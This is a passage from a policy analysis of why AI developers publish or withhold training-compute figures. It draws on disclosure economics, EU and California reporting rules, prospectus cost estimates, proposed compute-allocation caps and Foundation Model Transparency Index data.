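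By publishing nothing, a company also avoids having to defend an old figure if the rules change. If AB 1 lowers California's threshold, a figure of 3×10^25 FLOP that is harmless today could become evidence that the law covers the model. If counting rules change, a company that had published only its pre-training compute might have to report a higher total to a regulator and explain the difference to anyone who suspected it of hiding compute.

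A developer would leave out its training compute figure whether it was worried about rivals, lawsuits, energy critics or future regulators, so readers can't tell its motive from the omission.

### Why silence ought to be revealing

Economists have a well-known argument that such silence should give developers away. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but may stay silent or be vague. If he promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he could have promised seven and charged more. If he promises nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

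The same process can start with a less suspicious audience. Suppose investors favor companies with more compute and know only that each company's figure is between 0 and 100. If every company is silent, investors assume the average, 50. Companies above 50 then gain by publishing. Once they publish, the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 publish too, which lowers the average to 12.5. This process, called unraveling, continues until every company with a figure above 0 has a reason to publish.

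In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer assumes any missing fact is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything. The result requires communication to be costless and the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something.

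Readers of AI companies' documents don't reason this way. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, few people concluded that the company had used very little. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about 67 times the published figure for GPT-3. Unraveling also requires readers to agree on what counts as bad news. An investor who admires scale should suspect a silent company of using too little compute, while a regulator should suspect it of using too much.

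### What stops the process

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can stop unraveling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, sets out a version in which a company publishes its value only if the value is at least T, where:

T − c = the average value of companies below T

Here c is the cost of disclosing, and T is the value above which companies publish. A company exactly at T gets T minus c if it publishes and the average value of the silent companies if it doesn't, and these two amounts are equal. Investors can be rational and still not treat silence as the worst possible news, because they know some decent companies found disclosure too expensive. If c is at least as large as the gap between the highest possible value and the average across all companies, nobody publishes.

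Smith lists studies of ordinary companies that fit this explanation. For instance, companies often redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and managers sometimes refuse to give amounts, places and dates on calls with investors. These companies plainly have the information, so the more natural reason for withholding it is that disclosure would harm them.

Smith's notes also help to explain why a developer might boast about a data centre but hide a model's FLOP. News of an advantage that belongs to one company discourages competitors, so the company has good reason to publish it. A $35 billion data centre is such an advantage, because few rivals can copy it. But news of an opportunity open to everyone attracts competitors, and a low FLOP figure for a strong model is evidence of a cheaper method that others might find.

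Doubt about whether a company has the information can also stop unraveling. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In the model that grew out of this work, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a share p of companies lack the information, Smith's equation gives a cut-off of:

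T = √p / (1 + √p)

When p is 10 per cent, informed companies in the bottom 24 per cent of the range can stay silent, but when p is 1 per cent, only those in the bottom 9 per cent can.

This is a poor explanation for missing FLOP figures. A developer can hardly plan a training run costing tens of millions of dollars without calculating its compute, and outsiders know this. Some doubt remains about unusual items such as synthetic data or discarded attempts. But in Dye's model the cut-off for publishing is always below the average, so companies with above-average compute would publish whenever they had a figure. The model can therefore explain silence only from a few companies with low compute.

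Limited attention may matter more. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then concludes that each missing fact is no better than the reported ones, a much milder judgement than extreme skepticism. A developer with a page of record benchmark scores could leave out its compute because the scores are more impressive. A reader could infer that the compute figure was less flattering than the scores, but not that it was bad.

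### When two audiences want opposite things

Grossman and Milgrom consider one kind of audience, but a public compute figure reaches investors, regulators and rivals at once. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a company whose choice of financing is visible to both investors and a competitor. Earlier work had concentrated on outcomes in which strong and weak companies behave differently and so reveal themselves. When a competitor is also watching, often the only reasonable outcomes are ones in which strong and weak companies behave alike, so observers can't tell them apart. The study is about financing, not disclosure, but a developer faces a similar problem when a figure that would impress investors would also inform a rival.

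Financing contracts are commitments, whereas a FLOP figure for a closed model is usually a claim that outsiders can't check. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) analyse claims that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can verify. They find that a second audience can make such a claim credible or destroy its credibility.

An invented example shows how a claim can be credible in public but not in private. Suppose a developer with a large training run would gain 3 if investors thought the run was large and lose 2 if regulators thought so. A developer with a small run would gain 2 and lose 3 from the same beliefs, perhaps because it has no safety team and would find regulation expensive. In private, both developers would tell investors that their run was large and regulators that it was small, so neither audience should believe them. In public, they have to tell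 everyone the same thing. Claiming a large run is then worth 3 − 2 = +1 to the developer that has one and 2 − 3 = −1 to the developer that doesn't, so both tell the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

The example works only because each developer's gains and losses depend on how large its run really was. If both gained 3 from investors and lost 2 to regulators by claiming a large run, both would make that claim in public and it would carry no information. One audience can also matter enough to decide the outcome. A company that depends on honest dealings with its investors may be truthful in public even though a rival is listening, but a company that cares most about misleading the rival loses its credibility with investors too.

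Farrell and Gibbons also describe a speaker who does best by revealing nothing. A boss has one promotion to offer and two candidates, each of whom will stay as long as she has a reasonable chance of getting it. If the boss announces his choice, the other candidate leaves, so he keeps both by saying nothing. Silence can help a developer in the same way. Investors and a regulator may both believe that its training run was probably large. The investors may fund it because they fear missing an opportunity, while the regulator may leave it alone because it can't show that the run was over the threshold, and it needs that evidence before it imposes duties.

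### An illustration with numbers

A small model combines the disclosure cost with the opposing audiences. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from measurements of any company. Suppose that:

- each company's compute, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1
- investors reward each unit of compute they believe a company has by an amount a
- regulators penalise each unit they believe it has by an amount b
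- publishing the figure costs c, mainly because rivals learn from it
- a company can stay silent but can't publish a false figure

A company that publishes receives (a − b)x − c. A silent company receives (a − b) times the average compute of all silent companies. If investors matter more than regulators, companies with a lot of compute have the most to gain from publishing. Let T be the cut-off above which they do so. The silent companies lie between 0 and T and average T/2, so a company exactly at the cut-off is indifferent when:

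(a − b)T − c = (a − b)T/2, which gives T = 2c / (a − b)

With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4. The top 60 per cent of companies publish, and investors correctly assume that the rest average 0.2.

If regulators matter as well, with b = 0.7, the cut-off becomes 0.4/0.3, or 1.33. This is higher than any company's compute, so no company publishes. Even the largest company, at x = 1, would receive 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 by publishing. If it stays silent, both audiences assume the average of 0.5 and it receives 0.15.

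If regulators matter more than investors, companies with little compute want to publish, and those with compute below 1 − 2c/(b − a) do. The table keeps a at 1 and c at 0.2.

| Regulators' weight, b | Net reward for compute, a − b | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Companies above 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Companies above 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Nobody |
| 1 | 0 | Nobody |
| 1.3 | −0.3 | Nobody |
| 1.7 | −0.7 | Companies below 0.43 |

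Opposing audiences are not enough by themselves. With b = 0.7 but no disclosure cost, the largest company would gain slightly by publishing, others would follow, and the process would unravel as before. A small cost is enough to stop it because the audiences have already cancelled most of the reward. In general, everyone is silent when c is at least half the difference between a and b:

| Regulators' weight, b (with a = 1) | Smallest disclosure cost that silences everyone |
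|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 |

An outsider who saw every company stay silent and considered only investors would conclude that secrecy was worth at least 0.5 to these companies. If b were 0.95, the true value could be a twentieth of that. Companies would also stay silent if they had strong motives in both directions and a minor reason not to disclose, such as the cost of a legal review, so silence alone doesn't show that compute figures are valuable trade secrets.

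The two explanations imply different outcomes if one audience changes. Suppose regulators became less important and b fell from 0.7 to 0.3. At a disclosure cost of 0.2, companies above 0.57 would start to publish, but at a cost of 0.6, none would. If a developer began disclosing soon after a regulatory risk disappeared, that would be evidence that secrecy had not been its main concern.

### Where the assumptions fail

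In the theoretical model, companies can't lie. A real developer can publish a false compute figure for a closed AI model with little risk that outsiders will prove it wrong, so audiences should partly discount any published figure. This makes publishing less rewarding and silence more likely, except where the developer's incentives make an unverifiable claim credible, as in the case Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

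An even spread of compute from 0 to 1 is also unrealistic, because a few companies use far more than the rest. Suppose the average were 0.1 instead of 0.5. With b = 0.7 and c = 0.2, the largest company would still receive 0.1 by publishing, but only 0.03 if everyone stayed silent, so it would publish and universal silence would break down. The result is more likely to hold if audiences consider a tenfold increase in compute equally important at any size, because companies are more evenly spread on that scale.

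The model also gives every company the same disclosure cost, an assumption that Smith notes critics often object to in Verrecchia's approach. A company with unusually efficient methods has more to lose from disclosure than one whose methods everybody knows. Since an efficient company may use less compute, x and c are probably related, and the companies that stay silent might not be the ones with the least compute. Investors' reward isn't fixed either, since they may admire a large training run before a release and a cheap one afterwards.

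In the model, audiences know nothing about a company unless it publishes. Real audiences have outside estimates, which can make it easier for a company to stay silent. If everyone already knows that a company's compute lies between 0.6 and 0.8, they will assume about 0.7 when it says nothing, so it can gain at most 0.1 by publishing, even if regulators don't matter. A disclosure cost of 0.2 would outweigh that gain. Better estimates make the exact figure less useful to rivals, but they also reduce what the company gains by publishing it.

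Companies in the model also decide only once, whereas real developers release AI models repeatedly. Smith observes that companies facing a disclosure cost would prefer to commit never to disclose, because publishing doesn't raise the average company's value, so the cost is a pure loss. A developer with a policy of never publishing compute gets some of this benefit, since readers can't infer anything about a particular AI model from its silence. But if a developer has published before, readers will see a missing figure for its next AI model as a choice.

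The least realistic assumption may be that regulators penalise each additional unit of compute. Real laws impose most duties at a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the duties cost 0.7, and regulators act only on published figures. With a = 1 and a disclosure cost of 0.05, companies above the threshold stay silent to avoid the duties. Their silence raises the average compute of silent companies to about 0.5, so companies with little compute can stay silent without being identified. Only companies between about 0.55 and 0.6 publish.

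Smith's notes describe a similar result from Alfred Wagenhofer in 1990, where a company that fears a harmful reaction to good news discloses only moderate values. In the threshold example, an outsider would see a cluster of published figures just below the legal line and none above it. This pattern might suggest false reporting, even though every published figure would be true and no company would have changed the size of its training run.

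## How do the motives change when reporting is compulsory?

When reporting is voluntary, a developer that would rather not show its training compute to every audience at once can disclose nothing. A legal duty to report removes that option, but the figure may go only to an official or an auditor, which weakens some of the reasons for withholding it.

### What European providers record and supply

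The technical documentation that the AI Act requires must state training time and energy use as well as training compute. Providers don't have to send it out when they release the model, but national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can request it. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents, which doesn't have to include training compute.

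The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that the Commission published in July 2025, includes a form for meeting the requirement. The provider gives the AI Office its training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4×10^25 FLOP, but gives national authorities only the order of magnitude. It also explains how it measured or estimated the total, and reports the training time in calendar days and in "hardware days", the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran. The provider keeps old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release.

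The hardware days make a low compute total harder to defend. The invented company in the first section used 1.3 million hardware days at about 40 per cent utilisation. If it reported 9.5×10^24 FLOP to get under the EU threshold, the same hardware days would imply utilisation of less than 9 per cent. It would have to falsify the hardware days too, or claim that its chips were almost idle for most of the run.

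Some providers don't use the form. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Both must still give the AI Office a compute figure on request, but they can choose how to present it.

A provider must notify the Commission when its model crosses the compute threshold, but a provider whose own count is below the threshold doesn't have to. This is a weak point, because officials may never see that count unless they request it.

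### What confidentiality changes

The Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. Unless the figure leaks, rivals, investors and recruits don't see it. In the previous section's numerical model, the disclosure cost c and the investors' reward a both fall almost to zero, leaving only the regulators' penalty, which applies at the threshold. A developer at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, has hardly any reason to give a false number in confidence. One at 1.1×10^25 FLOP has the same reason to understate as before, and can no longer impress investors with a larger number.

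Farrell and Gibbons showed that a second audience can sometimes keep a speaker honest, but confidentiality also removes that safeguard. A developer could report 9×10^24 FLOP to the AI Office while letting investors believe the run was far larger, and neither audience would know what the other had heard. The regulator therefore has to rely on its own checks. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders may learn that a model is on the list, but not how much compute it used.

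A recent case suggests that developers distinguish between showing information to an outsider and publishing it. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR's assessors see confidential evidence but redacted most of what they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted material. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* similarly suggests that companies could share some sensitive measurements only with governments or auditors. A company that agrees to such an assessment may be more open than one that a regulator compels, but the redactions support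 the idea that developers' secrecy is mainly meant to keep information from rivals.

### What US states ask for

California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois don't require developers to report a compute figure, even confidentially, though New York's regulator could ask for one in the disclosure statements it collects.

California already has confidential channels that developers could use to report a model's training compute. SB 53 exempts incident reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from the state's public-records law. It also lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years. Requiring developers to report compute through such a channel would reduce their secrecy only slightly. Without that requirement, a California official who doubts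 that a model is exempt has to open an investigation to get a number that a European official could request.

### What two prospectuses revealed

The most informative compulsory figures so far are the totals for R&D compute spending in MiniMax's and Z.ai's prospectuses. To set the cost of final training runs against them, Denain and Wu took each model's training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars:

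cost = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used H800s, paid $1.50 to $3 an hour for each chip, and achieved utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. Developers pay for compute months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each year of spending with the models released in the year that began one quarter later. They ran the calculation 50,000 times, drawing new values from the assumed ranges each time.

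| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |

The OpenAI row is an earlier Epoch AI estimate and doesn't come from a prospectus.

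The share of MiniMax's R&D compute budget that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. At $51 million, that model alone would have cost more than the central estimate for all of MiniMax's final runs, and final runs would have taken about half of the budget. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

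Z.ai's figure covers only the computing services it bought from others and excludes its own hardware, so the true share for final runs could be lower than 12.3 per cent. For all three companies, final runs probably account for more of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments and each dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. The utilisation assumed for reinforcement learning is also unsettled. The main text gives it as 5 to 20 per cent and the appendix as 1 to 10 per cent, and halving it doubles the estimated cost.

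Even so, if exploration takes most of the budget, developers have a reason to keep secrets, because a rival that learns which ideas worked can skip much of the expense. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the leaders should therefore spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it.

### What accounts can and can't show

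A company has less freedom to misreport its spending than to misreport a voluntary FLOP figure. When it rents chips, an auditor can compare the supplier's invoice, the bank's record of the payment and the revenue the supplier books. Leaving out $20 million of cloud bills to look efficient would also understate the company's losses, which could expose it to claims from investors. Adding $20 million to look powerful would mean reporting a larger loss. No second party keeps a matching record of a FLOP count, and changing the count doesn't affect any other number in the accounts.

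A listed developer has more discretion over how it divides its compute spending between R&D and serving customers. Suppose it has revenue of $100 million and spends $60 million on compute for customers and $60 million on compute for R&D. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 40 per cent. If it reclassified $10 million of the customer compute as R&D, the margin would rise to 50 per cent and its total loss would stay the same. Investors often value a company on its margin, so the developer has a reason to make R&D look larger. An auditor can question the split, but has to rely on the company's records of what each chip was doing.

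Spending is also a poor guide to FLOP. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, MiniMax's $141 million could have bought 2.5×10^25 FLOP at the highest price and lowest utilisation, or 1.2×10^26 at the lowest price and highest utilisation. Readers therefore can't use the prospectus to estimate the research compute to within a factor of four, let alone the compute used for any one model.

A single training run is too small a share of spending to stand out in the largest companies' accounts. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending relied on press reports, according to Epoch AI's notes on the data, but Anthropic has since filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third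 quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour for an H100 would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that. Accurate accounts could therefore look much the same whether they included several such runs or none.

### Anthropic's measurements of its own compute

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, which supporters call "pacing". Days later the company published three measurements that could help outsiders track a slowdown: how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

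From 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI R&D went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The share was about 12 per cent when Anthropic counted only research that AI systems carried out. Anthropic called these estimates conservative. It left out work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which check for misuse. It also cautioned that the share is a poor measure of overall effort, because safety research often needs less compute than training does.

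A company can publish these percentages without telling a rival how large its models are, because nobody can convert them into FLOP without the total. The relative units on OpenAI's GPT-4 charts have the same attraction. The likely temptation is to make the safety share look larger, and Anthropic's counting rule worked against that by leaving out work that also served another purpose. If such work had taken another 10 per cent of R&D compute, Anthropic could have reported 16 per cent by counting it as safety research. But no penalty or limit depended on the figure, and the company chose both the week and the method. The same amount of safety work would have been a larger share in a week without a large training run.

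In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes that would need common methods and independent verification before anyone could use them to compare companies. It says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### A proposal to verify the division

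In November the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a system of this kind for the whole industry. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that companies should regularly report how they divide their compute and have outside auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. He would like the results to be public but considers verification more important.

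Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure. A company logs every job that its chips perform, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. It converts different chips into a common unit. A mixture of AI systems and staff then classifies each job according to whether it contributes to "capabilities", which includes any work that makes models more able even if it also makes them safer. The company estimates how much of its hardware was idle and publishes the division. Larsen and Dean would then cap the capabilities share, and suggest 15 per cent. They illustrate the idea with an invented company and a somewhat looser limit:

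| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer requests that feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A verified capabilities share might start the unraveling that a FLOP figure doesn't. The auditor makes lying difficult, and disclosure should do a company little harm because a percentage gives rivals less information than a total. Once a few companies proved that they were holding back, readers would have reason to suspect the others. Larsen and Dean hope for a similar effect, which they call a "race to the top". But this would only work if the audience rewarded restraint, and an investor who wants the fastest developer may see a high capabilities share as good news.

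### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on 7 December 2026. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports showing how they split their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Outsiders would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the compute a developer could use to build more capable systems.

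The California bill targets the five fastest-moving labs, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps on computing power every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Mowshowitz says it would also set minimum spending on safety and security and require companies to wait before using new models in their own AI research. Lawmakers may change any of this, since the legislative session begins in earnest only in January 2027.

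### From the total to the category

A cap on the share of compute in a category changes which numbers are worth misreporting. A developer gains under the EU's threshold by understating its total compute, but understating every category by a fifth achieves nothing under a proportional cap, because the shares stay the same.

Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 180,000 of them, or 18 per cent, for capabilities research. A cap of 15 per cent allows 150,000. The company can comply by moving 30,000 chips to other work. If it prefers to misreport, it has three options:

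| How the company reaches 15 per cent on paper | Chips it must misreport |
|---|---|
| Relabel research as safety work or customer service | 30,000 |
| Leave research chips out of the report altogether | About 35,300 |
| Claim extra chips that do no research | 200,000 |

Omitting chips takes more than relabelling because it shrinks the total as well as the research. If h is the number of chips it omits, the company needs:

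(180,000 − h) / (1,000,000 − h) = 0.15

Relabelling is also easier to defend. Leaving a cluster out makes the report plainly false, and someone may find the cluster's power bill, while whether a job was safety research can be a matter of judgement. Inflating the total is the least efficient method, but it completely reverses the old motive. For every 100 chips that a company adds to its total, the cap allows it 15 more for research. A developer could also raise its total honestly, by serving more customers or keeping old hardware.

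Lifland says developers could defeat verification by misleading auditors about compute they can see or by using compute they can't see. He also mentions a harder case, in which a company uses another company's public model for its own research. The seller's chips would be serving a customer, and the buyer would have no chips to report. Two developers that bought research help from each other could therefore both report less research than took place.

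The definition of "capabilities" would determine how much relabelling is possible. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the rules for counting compute in February 2025, the only openly available guidelines they knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies. Under a cap, it would matter far more who writes the rules. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid the label. They point out that counting all of a company's work as capabilities would achieve this, but would give companies no reason to move compute to safety. They therefore exempt some narrow safety and product work, and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

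Anthropic's September rule counted work with two purposes as capabilities, and the only disadvantage to the company was a less flattering percentage. Under SB 27, the same rule could reduce its research time, and the minimum for safety spending would give it a second reason to classify ambiguous projects as safety. Managers could also choose projects for their labels, favouring a safety study that happened to improve the model over a capabilities study that improved it equally. Every report would then be true, but the cap would slow progress less than readers would expect from the figures.

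A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses gives a rough idea of the stakes:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour stays the same, a company that relabels enough work to use 18 per cent of its compute for research instead of 15 gets 20 per cent more R&D compute and progresses about 9 per cent faster. Cutting the research share from 66 per cent to 15 would roughly halve the rate of progress. Tadepalli also argues that as AI makes researchers more productive, companies have more reason to expand R&D compute alongside them. The gain from escaping a cap would therefore grow as AI improved.

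In the longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that a slowdown would put heavy pressure on the reports and that their basic procedure could not withstand it. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for research could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

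Quarterly adjustments would add motives that depend on timing. If officials based the first caps on what companies were already doing, a developer would gain by reporting a high research share beforehand. If they later tightened the cap on any company that met it comfortably, companies would have a reason to stay close to the limit. The five-lab rule works like a threshold without a fixed number, because the fifth-fastest lab could escape the rule by appearing slower than the sixth.

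A listed company would be constrained by conflicting incentives. When computing could be classed either way, calling it research in the company's accounts raises its gross margin, while under SB 27 the company would benefit from calling the same computing customer service. The two reports would define research differently, so some discrepancies would be legitimate. But an auditor who saw both could ask about any large cluster classed as research in one and customer service in the other.

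## What do the public disclosures show?

European regulators can ask for exact compute figures in confidence, but outsiders can test explanations of developers' motives only against what the companies have published and left out. The motives would lead to different patterns of disclosure.

If many developers are avoiding legal thresholds, compute figures should bunch just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, with a gap just above, and companies that used to publish figures should stop when the laws take effect. If developers mainly want prestige, the largest training runs should come with published figures. If they are guarding secrets from rivals, disclosures should shrink as more money depends on their models, whatever the law requires, and other technical details should be missing too. Export controls should make Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, or report low figures.

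Silence alone often fits more than one motive, so timing and comparisons between companies are more useful.

### How many models have a figure?

On 7 December 2026, Our World in Data, a research site linked to the University of Oxford, published *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), an analysis of training compute figures for notable AI models since 1950. The analysis used Epoch AI's database and separated the figures developers reported from those Epoch AI estimated. Most were estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

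*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), a summary by one of the authors, reports that half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers can't estimate their compute. Most of the missing models are leading ones. A separate timeline of leading models has no compute figures from developers, and almost every model from the past year lacks even a rough estimate.

The count of reported figures depends on how the analysis classifies them. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, the page behind the chart, treats a model as reported if the developer's own total is among Epoch AI's sources. If a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens but not the total, the model counts as estimated, even though any reader could work out the total by multiplication. The analysis therefore understates how much developers of open-weight models disclose.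 It is fairer to developers of the leading closed models, who usually publish neither the total nor the numbers needed to calculate it.

The authors want publication to be compulsory, and they contrast the missing figures with recent promises. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". OpenAI has released figures on its data centres' power and Anthropic on how it divides its compute between uses, but neither set includes a model's FLOP.

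### What the Transparency Index measured

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately, and their scores matched in 89 per cent of cases.

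Nine of the questions concern compute. They cover the compute used in the final training run, the total including R&D, the length of the run, the hardware, who provided it, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

| Company | Compute questions answered, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
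| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

The four companies with one point earned it by disclosing that they used their own data centres. Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, reported how much compute they used for their final training runs and for R&D.

Both companies' models were probably well below every legal threshold. IBM reported a cost of $2 million for the final pre-training run of its Granite 3 8B model. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the EU's threshold. Writer spent about $6 million on compute, enough for 4.3×10^24 FLOP on the same assumptions. Neither company had much to fear from regulators, and the leading developers could learn little from their figures. Both also sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for such details before they buy. Their openness therefore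 doesn't show which motive leads other companies to withhold their figures.

Some companies explained why they withheld information. Google told the researchers that FLOP totals, together with parameter counts, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and could help bad actors reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same statement about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. These replies support the secrecy explanation, but a company avoiding a legal threshold would be unlikely to admit it.

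Wan and colleagues also found that companies were least open about the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most compute. Secrecy would produce this pattern, because the largest models usually have the most commercial value. Thresholds could also produce it, because they cover the largest models.

### How much did transparency fall?

The Index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by four of the Index's authors, cautions that the criteria changed between those years. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others harder.

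The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22. The nine companies that appeared in both editions averaged 49, about 5 or 6 points lower than in 2024. Most of the 17-point fall therefore came from the change in companies, and harder questions may explain some of the rest.

Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies the researchers approached submitted reports, but in 2025 only 30 per cent did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters for compute because some companies had disclosed their FLOP for the first time in the 2024 reports. By declining to write a new report, a company can stop disclosing its compute without removing anything from its own website.

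Individual answers are better evidence of a decline than the average. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use, carbon emissions and the size of its training data. Its 2024 compute figure was about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold, so it is unlikely to have stopped because of the threshold unless its next model was far larger. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but withheld the name in 2025. The name would not have revealed whether any model was over a threshold.

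Meta's change is harder to judge. In 2024 it disclosed using 16,000 A100 chips, while in 2025 it gave 7.38 million H100-hours for its Llama 4 models but no number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss of transparency. But readers can estimate compute from the newer figure, since 7.38 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation come to about 1.05×10^25 FLOP for the models together. To do the same with a number of chips, they would need to know how long the chips ran. DeepSeek also got no point on the Index for final-run compute, although readers can calculate V3's from its published parameters and tokens. A developer can therefore score low on the Index and still disclose enough for a fairly good estimate.

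### Open and closed models

Developers that release their models' weights disclose more about compute. The Index's five open-weight developers answered 40 per cent of the compute questions, compared with 17 per cent for the eight closed ones. Without IBM and Writer, the shares fall to 25 per cent and 5 per cent.

A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 provides a second comparison. It contains 33 publicly announced models that Epoch AI believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, with each estimate labelled high-precision, low-precision or speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number at all. Sorting the list by developer gives:

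| Developers | Models | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 19 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Other US companies | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese companies | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral and Aramco | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, both open-weight models, are in the high-precision group. Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee a precise estimate, though. Mistral Large 2 is also open-weight, but Epoch AI had to combine details of an earlier model, the training cluster and test scores to produce a low-precision figure.

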